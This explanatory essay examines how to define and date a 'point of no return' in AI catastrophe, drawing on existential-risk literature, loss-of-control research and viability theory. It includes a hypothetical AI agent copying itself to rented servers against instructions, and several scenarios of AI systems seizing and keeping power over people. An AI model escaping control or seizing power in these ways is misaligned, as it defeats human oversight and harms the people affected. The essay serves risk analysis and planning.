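# The point of no return in AI catastrophe: how to define it, date it and tell permanent loss from recoverable loss

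## What a point of no return is and who needs to define one

A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent a loss or undo it. In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), it is the moment after which people can no longer regain control from AI systems, or can no longer repair the harm those systems have done. Researchers and governments use the idea to distinguish disasters that humanity could recover from, however terrible, from disasters that would permanently determine its future. They define it differently, and the date they give depends on the definition.

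### The date of the event and the date of the last chance

The phrase "point of no return" comes from air navigation, where it means the time or place in a flight after which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to get back to the airfield it left. Suppose an aircraft sets out over an ocean with fuel for ten hours, flies at 800 kilometres an hour in still air, and can land only where it took off. It reaches its point of no return after five hours, 4,000 kilometres out. The engines run as before and the passengers notice nothing. An accident investigator would date the disaster to the tenth hour, when the engines stop, but the pilot needs to know about the fifth hour to turn back in time.

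The pilot's five-hour limit depends on the wind and on where the aircraft can land. With a tailwind of 100 kilometres an hour on the way out and the same wind as a headwind on the way home, the aircraft has to turn back after about four hours and 22 minutes. Suppose instead that there is no wind, but there is an island with a runway on the route, 6,000 kilometres from the start. After the fifth hour the pilot still cannot get home, but can land safely on the island, even after flying past it for up to an hour and a quarter. The last chance to save everyone on board then comes at eight hours and 45 minutes. Whether the fifth hour was a point of no return depends on whether "return" means getting home or landing safely anywhere.

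An AI catastrophe has the same two dates, but people may still be able to reverse it after it happens. Suppose that a group of AI systems takes control of the world's governments in 2040, that nobody could have stopped it after 2035, and that people could still have taken power back until 2042. The point of no return is then 2042, when the last chance to reverse the takeover ends. If the takeover had been impossible to reverse from its first day, the point of no return would have been 2035, five years before the takeover happened.

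People who estimate such risks have had to choose between the two dates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) gave probabilities for catastrophes over the next hundred years, some of which, such as climate change, take effect long after their causes. For these, Ord estimated the probability that the point of no return, rather than the final disaster, would fall within the century, according to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The forecaster Kokotajlo applied the idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*.

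### Existential and global catastrophes

The standard vocabulary for permanent losses comes from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A stolen car is an endurable harm, while a fatal car crash and a life sentence in prison are both terminal, even though the prisoner stays alive. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole. If it came about, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

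Later definitions keep both parts of this one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord allows that a little of the potential may survive, and Convergence Analysis, a research group, would add this to the definition with the words "the vast majority". Taken together, these definitions make an existential catastrophe extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe.

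"Global catastrophe" is a wider and looser term. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, whether or not the damage lasts. The collapse of civilisation counts as a global catastrophe by default. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible. If humanity can regain what it lost, the catastrophe is recoverable.

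This distinction does not depend on the number of dead. In 2002 Bostrom called a world war fought with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich extremely horrible, but he classed them as endurable rather than existential disasters only because humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, which would leave eighty million people out of eight billion. Bostrom thought one might expect humanity to rebuild even after a complete collapse. That expectation is untested, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, but anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent still needs to explain, as Bostrom said, why recovery would not occur.

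Conversely, a permanent catastrophe need not kill anyone. Of the four classes of existential risk in Bostrom's 2013 paper, only the first is extinction. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. In the third, it reaches maturity in a dismally and irreparably flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. One of Ord's examples is a world that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, who suffers nothing at the time but may feel the loss for life.

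It is reasonable to doubt whether this last kind of case is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a stable life at today's level would be a perfectly good future will say it is not, and no fact about the scenario can settle the dispute, because it is about what humanity's potential consists of. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. The definitions therefore require that most of the potential be lost for good, but leave whoever applies them to decide, in part, what that potential is.

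### Misalignment, loss of control and disempowerment

Three further terms describe how AI might bring such an outcome about. Writers often run them together, though each can occur without the others.

An AI system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a scenario with the same kind of error on a much larger scale, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but harmless, and its makers could switch it off.

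Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Other definitions are stricter or looser. Misalignment is one route to loss of control, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes others that don't require a hostile system, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, or a society relying on AI for so long that it loses the skills to do without it.

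The phrase also doesn't specify who has lost control, or of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, one group can be in control while another has lost it, and people can lose control of something minor while keeping control of what matters more to them. They can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they depend on.

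Disempowerment is more about the position people are in than about how any particular system behaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In its absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. In its relative form, people may live as well as they do now or better, while AI systems make a growing share of the economic decisions. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes kinds of disempowerment by what the AI systems do: they may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key part in determining the future.

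Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but irreversibly lose the power to shape their collective future. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an existential catastrophe, and its relative form is the clearest AI example of a permanent loss that doesn't have to kill anyone.

A hypothetical case shows how these terms differ. A company's AI agent copies itself to rented servers against instructions, and engineers find and delete every copy three weeks later. The agent was misaligned, and it was out of control for three weeks, but humanity was never disempowered and never passed a point of no return.

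### Who needs a definition

A forecaster who gives a date needs to define the point of no return, because "AI takeover in 2040" and "too late by 2035" can be the same forecast. In the example above, two forecasters who agreed about every event and thought the takeover irreversible could still publish dates five years apart. A government that treated the later date as its deadline might start work in 2036, when it was already too late for that work to succeed.

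A risk assessor needs a definition of the point of no return to know which outcomes to add up. In 2013 Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had looked into it, and noted that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. These estimates are meant to cover only permanent losses. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 20 per cent, thinks one in four of these would be permanent, and adds 3 per cent for permanent disempowerment without mass death. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 8 per cent (5 plus 3), and the chance of either sort of catastrophe is 23 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a headline could report either as the risk of "AI catastrophe".

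Careless wording has caused this kind of trouble in print. In a model of pandemics arising from research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues, whom Convergence Analysis cites, pointed out that this could mean either that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause extinction or that one in ten thousand would carry some risk of it. Readers have to work out for themselves that the second reading is implausible, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction.

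A government needs a definition to decide when to act and how much damage to accept in acting. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control scenarios into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. The first kind calls for response plans. The most extreme response to a hostile AI system could include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepting catastrophic harm to the public to prevent an existential outcome. A government could justify such an order only if it believed that the loss would otherwise be permanent and that the shutdown would still work. If it were wrong, it could cause a catastrophe to prevent a loss people could have recovered from, or add a second catastrophe to one it could no longer stop.

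The trigger also has to come while corrective measures can still work. On the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, that means before level 5, the stage at which they are ineffective. Emergency planners may therefore prefer a definition that does not mention reversibility. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control by the failure of human oversight and its potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials can apply that definition on the first day of an incident, when nobody knows yet whether the loss is reversible.

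For scenarios where recovery is impossible, Gruetzemacher offers no response plan, only preparation beforehand. For instance, physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure that stay under human control could make recovery extremely costly instead of impossible. A point of no return therefore depends partly on the danger and partly on what people have built in advance, and a government that treats its date as fixed will overlook the effect of preparation.

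### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who wants to define a point of no return has to decide first what would count as recovery. For a pilot, it could mean getting home or only landing alive. For humanity, it could mean anything from the survival of some people to the return of everything that was lost. A more demanding standard makes the point of no return earlier or leaves it unchanged.

The next part of the definition is the test for whether the point has passed. Under the feasibility test, it has passed when no available course of action leads to recovery. Under the probability test, it has passed when recoverability, the highest chance of recovery that any available course of action gives, falls below a chosen threshold. Under the decision test, it has passed when a named actor's choices no longer significantly affect the outcome.

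When a point of no return occurs depends on whose actions are being considered. On an aircraft heading for a crash, a passenger can do very little throughout the flight, while the pilot can do a great deal until the last chance to prevent the crash has passed. An AI company, a national government and humanity acting together differ at least as much in what they can do, so a date for the point of no return is incomplete unless it specifies the actor.

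The chance of recovery could disappear suddenly or gradually. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found accounts in the literature that range from a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory to a dependence on AI that builds up over years. A sudden loss has a clear date, but the year assigned to a gradual one may depend on the threshold chosen.

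Someone who has settled everything else still has to decide how to weigh a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss against a 30 per cent chance of a recoverable one. The answer depends on how much of the future the permanent loss would take away.

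## Deciding what would count as recovery

Recovery from an AI catastrophe could mean any of five things: the harm stops, people can again shut down or direct the AI systems, human institutions again decide collective matters, living standards return to their earlier level, or humanity's long-run prospects do. Anyone defining a point of no return has to choose among these, because a world can meet one criterion and fail another.

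### Five criteria and the gaps between them

Suppose AI systems cut off electricity to half the world's cities while they take over the world's chip factories, then restore power once they have the factories. The harm has stopped, but nobody can switch the systems off or give them instructions, and they could do it again.

Suppose next that engineers regain a working off switch, but only after ministries, banks and hospitals have followed the systems' decisions for twenty years and no longer employ anyone who could do the work. A shutdown would stop the food supply, so ministers sign whatever the systems recommend, and human institutions decide nothing that matters even though people can shut the systems down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that stopping one machine may neither stop the wider process it belongs to nor reverse what that process has already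 done. Chin and colleagues doubt that people need direct control over AI systems, provided they keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

Human institutions could also regain real authority without living standards recovering, for example if the war that restored elected governments also destroyed most power stations and cut incomes by two-thirds. It also matters whose living standards an assessor measures. *Goliath's Curse*, a book by the researcher Luke Kemp, examines how past collapses affected the average person's living conditions. According to *The people's history of collapse*, a forum post about the book, people see collapse as uniquely bad because they take the accounts of the richest people of the past as typical.

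Finally, living standards could recover while humanity's long-run prospects do not. For example, people might govern the Earth as before and live as well as they did in 2030, while AI systems that have left the planet control the rest of the solar system and let nobody leave Earth. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord spoke of humanity reaching other stars, of which our galaxy alone has a hundred billion. On that view, confinement to one planet would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential.

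The five criteria need not be met in order. After a collapse that leaves survivors farming by hand, the old living standards may not return for generations, but humanity's long-run prospects may be intact if the survivors' descendants will rebuild. Whether the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe depends only on those prospects. A government handling an incident may prefer a criterion it can check within weeks, such as whether its officials can shut the systems down.

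An assessor can also require several things at once. Sienicki and Sienicki require human survival, enough civilisational capacity for a viable future, and meaningful human agency, meaning that people can in practice challenge and revise the decisions that shape their future. Keeping one of these does not make up for permanently losing another. Suppose the chance of keeping or regaining each is 90 per cent for survival, 80 per cent for capacity and 70 per cent for agency. Multiplying these gives a 50 per cent chance of keeping or regaining all three, which is too low because the losses overlap. Human extinction would also end civilisation and human agency. Allowing for that overlap puts the chance between 60 and 70 per cent.

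### Regaining one kind of power without another

Even "people regain power" is ambiguous. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives) and disenfranchisement (the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation).

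Domination could end while disenfranchisement continues. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Systems that grew past this zone might stop interfering with people, who could no longer help or threaten them. People would then be free to run their own lives, but if the systems kept directing the economy and technological development, humanity would have no more say in its future than before.

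Human incapacitation could end while AI systems remained in power. An AI system might get the labour it wants by growing rich and paying wages, and might protect itself by denying people a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Daily life under such a system could be good. Conversely, people might regain full control of their governments but struggle to feed themselves because AI-run industry had poisoned the planet's soil and water.

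These forms also differ in what the AI systems would have to give up. If one party dominates, another is dominated, so people can escape domination only if the AI systems lose their power over them or come to hold it legitimately. The capacity to live well can grow for several parties at once, as in Bales's example of a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich while other people become healthier and can do more with their lives. People could therefore regain good lives without any AI system losing power, and an assessor who looks only at how people live could report a recovery while the takeover continued.

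### Living well under AI rule that nobody can end

Suppose people are healthy, rich and content under AI rulers they can never remove. This is close to a permanent version of the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that people would want to be the family pet.

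Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this outcome would be a disaster however kind the AI was. The argument rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. A superintelligent AI would have that power. It might consult people before acting, but they could not stop it if it ignored them, whereas citizens can in the last resort overthrow a government. Sparrow allows that people might stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them, but doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Such limits would also make permanent any mistake in the AI's idea of what people's interests are.

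People's contentment is weak evidence against this argument. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives the example of defenders of slavery, who claimed that food, shelter and education made up for the loss of freedom, and that a happy slave therefore did not need to be freed.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who on a common philosophical conception is more powerful than any AI and whom people could neither resist nor remove. If domination by a friendly AI is reason enough not to want it to exist, people should not want God to exist either. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The comparison has force for those people, but it leaves out the practical difference that God's goodness, on the conception Luck uses, follows from his nature, while an AI system's friendliness would depend on engineers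 having got it right.

That difference supports a second argument for calling the outcome a catastrophe, one that does not depend on any theory of freedom. Bales notes that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, because the people who care about humanity's survival no longer make the decisions. Suppose the rulers' goodwill has one chance in a thousand of failing in any given year. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is then about 37 per cent, and disenfranchised people could not remove their rulers at the first sign of trouble.

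The case against calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe is that the definition requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. If the AI rulers were reliable, cured diseases, settled other planets and left people free in their private lives, humanity might not have lost most of its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that permanent disempowerment is existential only when it is extensive enough to curtail that potential, and that deciding this involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment might be desirable, since a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

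The disagreement is about whether self-government is part of what people could have achieved or only a means to good lives. Someone who thinks it is a large part should call comfortable AI rule a catastrophe as soon as it becomes permanent. Someone who thinks it is only a means should first ask how secure the good lives are. This choice can change an estimate more than anything else in it. If comfortable, permanent AI rule has a probability of 10 per cent and all other existential outcomes together have 5 per cent, the total is 15 per cent if such rule counts as a catastrophe and 5 per cent if it does not. An assessor can make that judgement clear by reporting the 10 per cent separately. The question does not arise if people could vote their AI rulers out but chose to keep them, because they would not have lost control permanently.

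### Who must recover, how soon, and by whose doing

If recovery means recovery by the people alive at the time, it has to happen within their lifetimes, and those the catastrophe kills can never recover. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe concern humanity as a whole, so recovery by the descendants of any surviving group would count. A definition could also include successors that are not biologically human. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they note that an assessor who thinks successors could preserve those prospects has to define continuity. Under a loose enough definition, humanity could count as having recovered through AI systems that had killed everyone.

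The word "humanity" can also obscure which people hold power. Under Bales's definition, even the "dictatorial whims of a single human" would count as human influence over civilisation. If a general regained command of the AI systems and ruled the world through them, humanity would by this definition no longer be disenfranchised, although almost nobody would have a say. Ord would not call that a recovery if it were permanent. One of his examples of an existential catastrophe is a "world in chains", in which people live extremely constrained lives under a global totalitarian regime.

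Whether a society counts as having recovered from a disaster depends on the time allowed. The video channel A Happier World, summarising a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives examples. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Europe took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, and the city of Rome took some 1,400 years to surpass its ancient peak. Only Hiroshima would count as recovered under a limit of ten or a hundred years, but all three would under a limit of ten thousand.

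The time limit for recovery also changes the date of the point of no return. Suppose a collapse in 2040 destroys nine-tenths of the world's output, and recovery means regaining the old level by 2140. If output grows by 3 per cent a year once rebuilding starts, regaining that level takes 78 years, so the point of no return is 2062, the last year in which rebuilding can start. At 2 per cent a year it takes 116 years, so recovery by 2140 is impossible from the day of the collapse. If the limit is ten thousand years, people could start rebuilding thousands of years after the collapse and still meet it at either rate.

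Failure to recover by a certain date does not show that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that assessors who measure such a failure report only that, and call the loss irreversible only if they explain why recovery would never become realistically possible.

People may also get their power back without doing anything to win it. Suppose the best available revolt has a 2 per cent chance of success and would get everyone killed if it failed, while people who just stay alive have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the AI systems break down within a century. Recoverability is 10 per cent if a breakdown counts as recovery, and 2 per cent if people must bring recovery about themselves. There is little reason to exclude luck from a forecast, but a government choosing what to do needs to know how much of the chance depends on its own actions.

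Whether it counts as recovery if the AI systems hand power back voluntarily is less clear. If the systems could take it away again, people would govern only as long as the systems let them, and by Sparrow's standard people would still be dominated. A criterion for recovery can exclude this case by requiring that people hold powers no AI system can revoke.

### What research on collapse shows, and where an opponent changes it

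Most research on recovery concerns the collapse of civilisation, and its findings are fairly encouraging. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, water, industrial farming and government, for more than six months, and considered whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. Rodriguez judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if a catastrophe killed half the world's population but left infrastructure intact, "very unlikely" if 90 per cent died in something like a nuclear war followed by severe cooling, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people. Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

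These judgements rest partly on Rodriguez's estimate that repopulating the Earth would take as few as 100 to 1,000 people. They also rest on leftover food and goods keeping some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. The work was a first step. Rodriguez reported spending five to ten hours researching the section on whether people could survive without modern systems, using popular books, newspapers and interviews with experts. The work also covered only extinction, not whether the survivors would stagnate or end up in a permanent dystopia.

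Rebuilding industry is harder than surviving. The channel A Happier World considers a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people and leaves 80 million, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. The survivors would have tools, buildings and recorded knowledge that nobody had then, and probably some engineers and chemists. Their main difficulty would be energy, because they would probably have to start with fossil fuels and the easily accessible coal is disappearing. The channel still expects them to re-industrialise, though it might take centuries.

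Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), also thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. In a comment on the channel's post, he wrote that it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for progress than today's. A world could therefore regain its population, industry and living standards without regaining its long-run prospects.

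In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years, allowing for repeated collapses. In each, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a fixed period and restarts with a fraction of its original stock. The results depended most on how fast the civilisation uses resources and how large a fraction it gets back. In the scenario of an authoritarian society short of resources, the first stock lasts about 333 years. After each collapse, the society lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 15 per cent of the stock, enough for 50 more years. Without random disasters, it is active for about 68 per cent of the thousand years. If it restarted with 30 per cent of the stock, it would be active for 80 per cent of the time.

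The model can't show whether a collapse would be permanent, because it restores some of the stock on schedule whenever resources run out or disaster strikes. Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery figures to fit each scenario's story rather than deriving them from observation. They also list AI misalignment among the random disasters, so a simulated civilisation brought down by AI restarts after the same delay as one brought down by any other disaster. That might be right if the AI system does its damage and stops working, but not if it keeps running and opposes the recovery.

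Rodriguez's argument faces the same difficulty. In one calculation, eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is still only about 1 in 3,000 if their fates are independent. Drought or disease might strike groups more or less independently, but an opponent that could search the whole planet might not. Even a 10 per cent chance that such an opponent finds and kills every group would raise the chance of extinction to at least 10 per cent, about 300 times as high. An opponent could also destroy the food stocks, tools and libraries on which the other hopeful findings depend.

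Very capable AI systems might ignore a few thousand farmers because they see no threat in them. But people who rebuilt power stations, chip factories and armies could become a threat again, which would give the AI systems a reason to stop them. The findings about survival may therefore apply to an AI catastrophe better than the findings about rebuilding. An assessor who wants to use the research on rebuilding should first explain what has happened to the AI.

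### A form of words

A criterion of recovery can fit into one sentence:

*Recovery means that [which people or successors] again [have or can do what], by [what date], [through their own actions, or whatever the cause].*

Someone estimating existential risk from a takeover in 2040 might write: "Recovery means that by 3040, whatever the cause, at least a million humans again make their own laws and can shut down any AI system that affects them, without needing its permission." A ministry planning for a system that has escaped its developer's control might write: "Recovery means that within 90 days of the system's escape, our own actions or those of our allies have restored our officials' ability to shut down every copy of it."

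## The feasibility test: is any way back still open?

The most direct test for a point of no return is whether anything people can do still leads to recovery. To apply this feasibility test, an assessor first defines recovery, then lists the situations the world could be in and marks the ones that count as recovery. The assessor also lists what happens if people do nothing special and what they can do instead. The answer follows logically from these inputs, so most disagreements over the answer concern what people can do.

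### States, moves and the set with a way back

A state is a situation the world can be in. By default, the world moves from one state to another, for instance as companies automate more jobs. In some states people can intervene, for example by closing a factory or going on strike. The acceptable states are those that meet the criterion of recovery. The point of no return is the moment when the world enters a state from which people can no longer reach an acceptable one.

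Two terms from viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits, make the feasibility test exact. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the viability kernel of a set as all the states from which some course of action keeps the system inside the set for ever, and the capture basin of a target as all the states from which some course of action reaches the target in finite time. Even the most severe control can't keep a system within its limits from a state outside the kernel, according to *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which applies the theory to shared natural resources.

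If A is the set of acceptable states and recovery has to last, the two terms combine:

*States with a way back = the capture basin of the viability kernel of A.*

If a brief return to an acceptable state is enough, the formula reduces to the capture basin of A, which may be a larger set and give a later date for the point of no return.

The world can leave either set only once, because any state from which it could return would already belong to the set. This assumes the list of moves is complete, but a later invention could add to it. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) account for changing conditions by treating time as part of the state, so the same situation in 2040 and in 2060 counts as two states with different moves. A deadline for recovery can be included in the same way.

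*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a procedure for finding a viability kernel. The procedure starts with the set of all states that allow at least one step without failure. It removes each action that leads outside this set, then each state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It must repeat them because a state can allow one safe step, or fifty, and still lead to certain failure.

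An assessor who stops the procedure early will date the point of no return too late. In *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits for a given number of steps is at least as large as the true kernel, and it shrinks towards the kernel as the number of steps rises. If people can keep control of AI systems for ten years but not for eleven, an assessor who looks only ten years ahead will wrongly conclude that the point of no return has not passed.

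### Shelters, backwaters and abysses

Heitzig and colleagues asked how humanity could keep the Earth's climate, ecosystems and economy in a desirable condition. They pictured humanity in a boat on a river with sunny (acceptable) and dark (unacceptable) stretches. The boat drifts unless people row, and in places the current is too strong for them. The main regions of the river differ in what people can do from there.

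| Region | What people can do from there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in acceptable states for ever without effort |
| Glade | Reach a shelter without leaving acceptable states |
| Lake | Stay in acceptable states for ever by constant effort, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable ones |
| Backwater | Stay in acceptable states for ever by constant effort, but never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to acceptable states again and again, but never stay in them |
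| Abyss | Delay a permanent stay in unacceptable states, but not avoid it |
| Trench | Never reach an acceptable state again |

A state outside these regions also has a way back if people can still get from it to a shelter or a backwater. If recovery has to last, the point of no return is therefore the moment the world enters an eddy, an abyss or a trench.

A backwater barely passes the feasibility test. Heitzig and colleagues describe a "machine world" in which people have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and must control nature in minute detail forever. A society that could stay in charge of its AI systems only by auditing them every day, and could never stop, would be in a similar position. As with the goodwill of AI rulers, even a small yearly chance of failure would make a serious lapse likely in the long run. Someone who doesn't regard endless vigilance as recovery can make the shelters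 the target instead. The point of no return is then the moment when people can no longer reach a shelter. Heitzig and colleagues call this the "no-regrets" boundary.

An abyss can look much better than a backwater. One of Heitzig and colleagues' small models shows why. Let *x* be a margin of safety that is acceptable while it is above zero, and let it change at the rate

*dx/dt = −r − x + u*

where *r* is a steady pressure on the margin and *u* is people's effort, which cannot exceed 1. For AI, *x* could stand for people's margin of control and *r* for the commercial pressure to hand over more decisions. Without effort the margin settles at −*r*, and with full effort at 1 − *r*. If *r* is negative, the margin stays positive by itself, and the world is in a shelter. If *r* is 0.4, the margin sinks to −0.4 without effort, but full effort can hold it at 0.6, which makes this a backwater. If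 *r* is 1.2, even full effort ends at −0.2, and every acceptable state is part of an abyss.

Suppose that *r* is 1.2, the margin starts at 5 and each unit of time is a decade. Control looks secure at first, with a margin more than eight times the one people could hold in the backwater. Without effort, people lose control in about 16 years. Full effort delays the loss to about 33 years, after which it is permanent. People could escape only by reducing the pressure itself. If they can do that, the assessor should have put it on the list of moves.

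A way back can stay open after things have started to go wrong. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) separates the "breaking time", when a system can no longer stay in its old condition, from the later point of no return. In its biological example, a regularly diluted population begins to crash but can still be saved until the last of it has died. Likewise, if AI systems seized power, people could be in an unacceptable state and still have a way out.

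In a lake, people have to choose between a good present and a safe future. A society that depends on AI systems it has to watch constantly might be able to shut them all down, go through ten years of poverty and rebuild an economy that needs no watching. It could also carry on as it is and accept that a single lapse could be fatal. Kittel and colleagues add that some lakes are time-limited, meaning people have to choose soon, before the current carries them out.

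### Why a way back has to survive small mistakes

Some routes to recovery are like a pencil balanced on its point, which is possible in theory but in practice falls at the slightest tremor. Heitzig and colleagues exclude these routes by requiring "stable reachability", which means that the route must run through a region where people can get as close as they like to the target from every point. If a small disturbance pushes them off course, they can continue from wherever they end up. This requirement exists because a model of a whole planet or society averages over many small events, so its users should expect small random pushes at any time.

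This requirement excludes only plans with no room for error. It would rule out a plan to regain control that works only if engineers on four continents cut the power at exactly the same instant, but it would allow a plan that tolerates an error of a thousandth of a second, even though no engineers could carry it out. Kittel and colleagues dropped the requirement, partly to simplify the computation, and said that doing so usually does not matter when a computer estimates the regions for a particular model.

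Climate researchers have used the same ingredients to calculate dates. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) defines the point of no return as the first year in which even the most extreme emission cuts on a given list come too late to meet a stated limit. The paper also notes that working out the boundaries between regions becomes tedious once a model has more than two variables. Kittel and colleagues' automated method handled three: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Nobody can draw an exact map of this kind for a society losing control of AI, but a very coarse one can still show what the date depends on.

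### Five states, from human control to a self-sufficient AI economy

In the following hypothetical example, a state is acceptable if people make their own laws and can shut down any AI system. The years show when each state begins if people make none of the moves in the last column.

| State | Begins | Acceptable? | Default | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervision: people direct AI systems and could run the economy without them | 2026 | Yes | Go to 2 | Limit automation and stay in 1 |
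| 2. Dependence: AI systems run most companies and ministries, under human orders | 2030 | Yes | Go to 3 | Retrain people, take the work back and return to 1 |
| 3. Replacement: AI-run factories build robots to do the remaining human jobs | 2034 | Yes | Go to 4 | Close the robot factories and return to 2 |
| 4. Takeover: AI systems hold power but still need tens of millions of workers | 2038 | No | Go to 5 | Strike until the systems give up power, and return to 3 |
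| 5. Self-sufficiency: AI systems hold power and need nobody | 2045 | No | Stay in 5 | Nothing |

In each of the three acceptable states, people have a move that keeps them in an acceptable state, so all three belong to the viability kernel. People can return from state 4 to state 3 by a strike, but no move leads out of state 5. The point of no return is 2045, seven years after the takeover.

The strike might not be an option, because the AI systems might always find enough people to work for them, willingly or under threat. State 4 would then lead only to state 5, and the point of no return would move to the day of the takeover in 2038.

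If people also can't close the robot factories, because the food supply has come to depend on them, state 3 leads only to state 4 and the point of no return moves to 2034. For the next four years people vote, make laws and could switch off any single system, but they are in an abyss because they can no longer avoid state 4.

If strikes work and only closing the factories is impossible, people in state 3 lose power, win it back by striking and lose it again, which makes states 3 and 4 an eddy. The point of no return is 2045 if regaining power once is enough, and 2034 if people have to be able to keep it.

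This world has no shelter, even with every move available, because supervision turns into dependence as soon as people stop limiting automation. All three acceptable states are backwaters. If a lasting change removed the pressure to automate, so that the world stayed in state 1 by default, state 1 would become a shelter and states 2 and 3 would become glades. The point of no return would still be 2045, but people would no longer need to keep working forever to stay safe.

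### Self-sufficient AI as a physical marker

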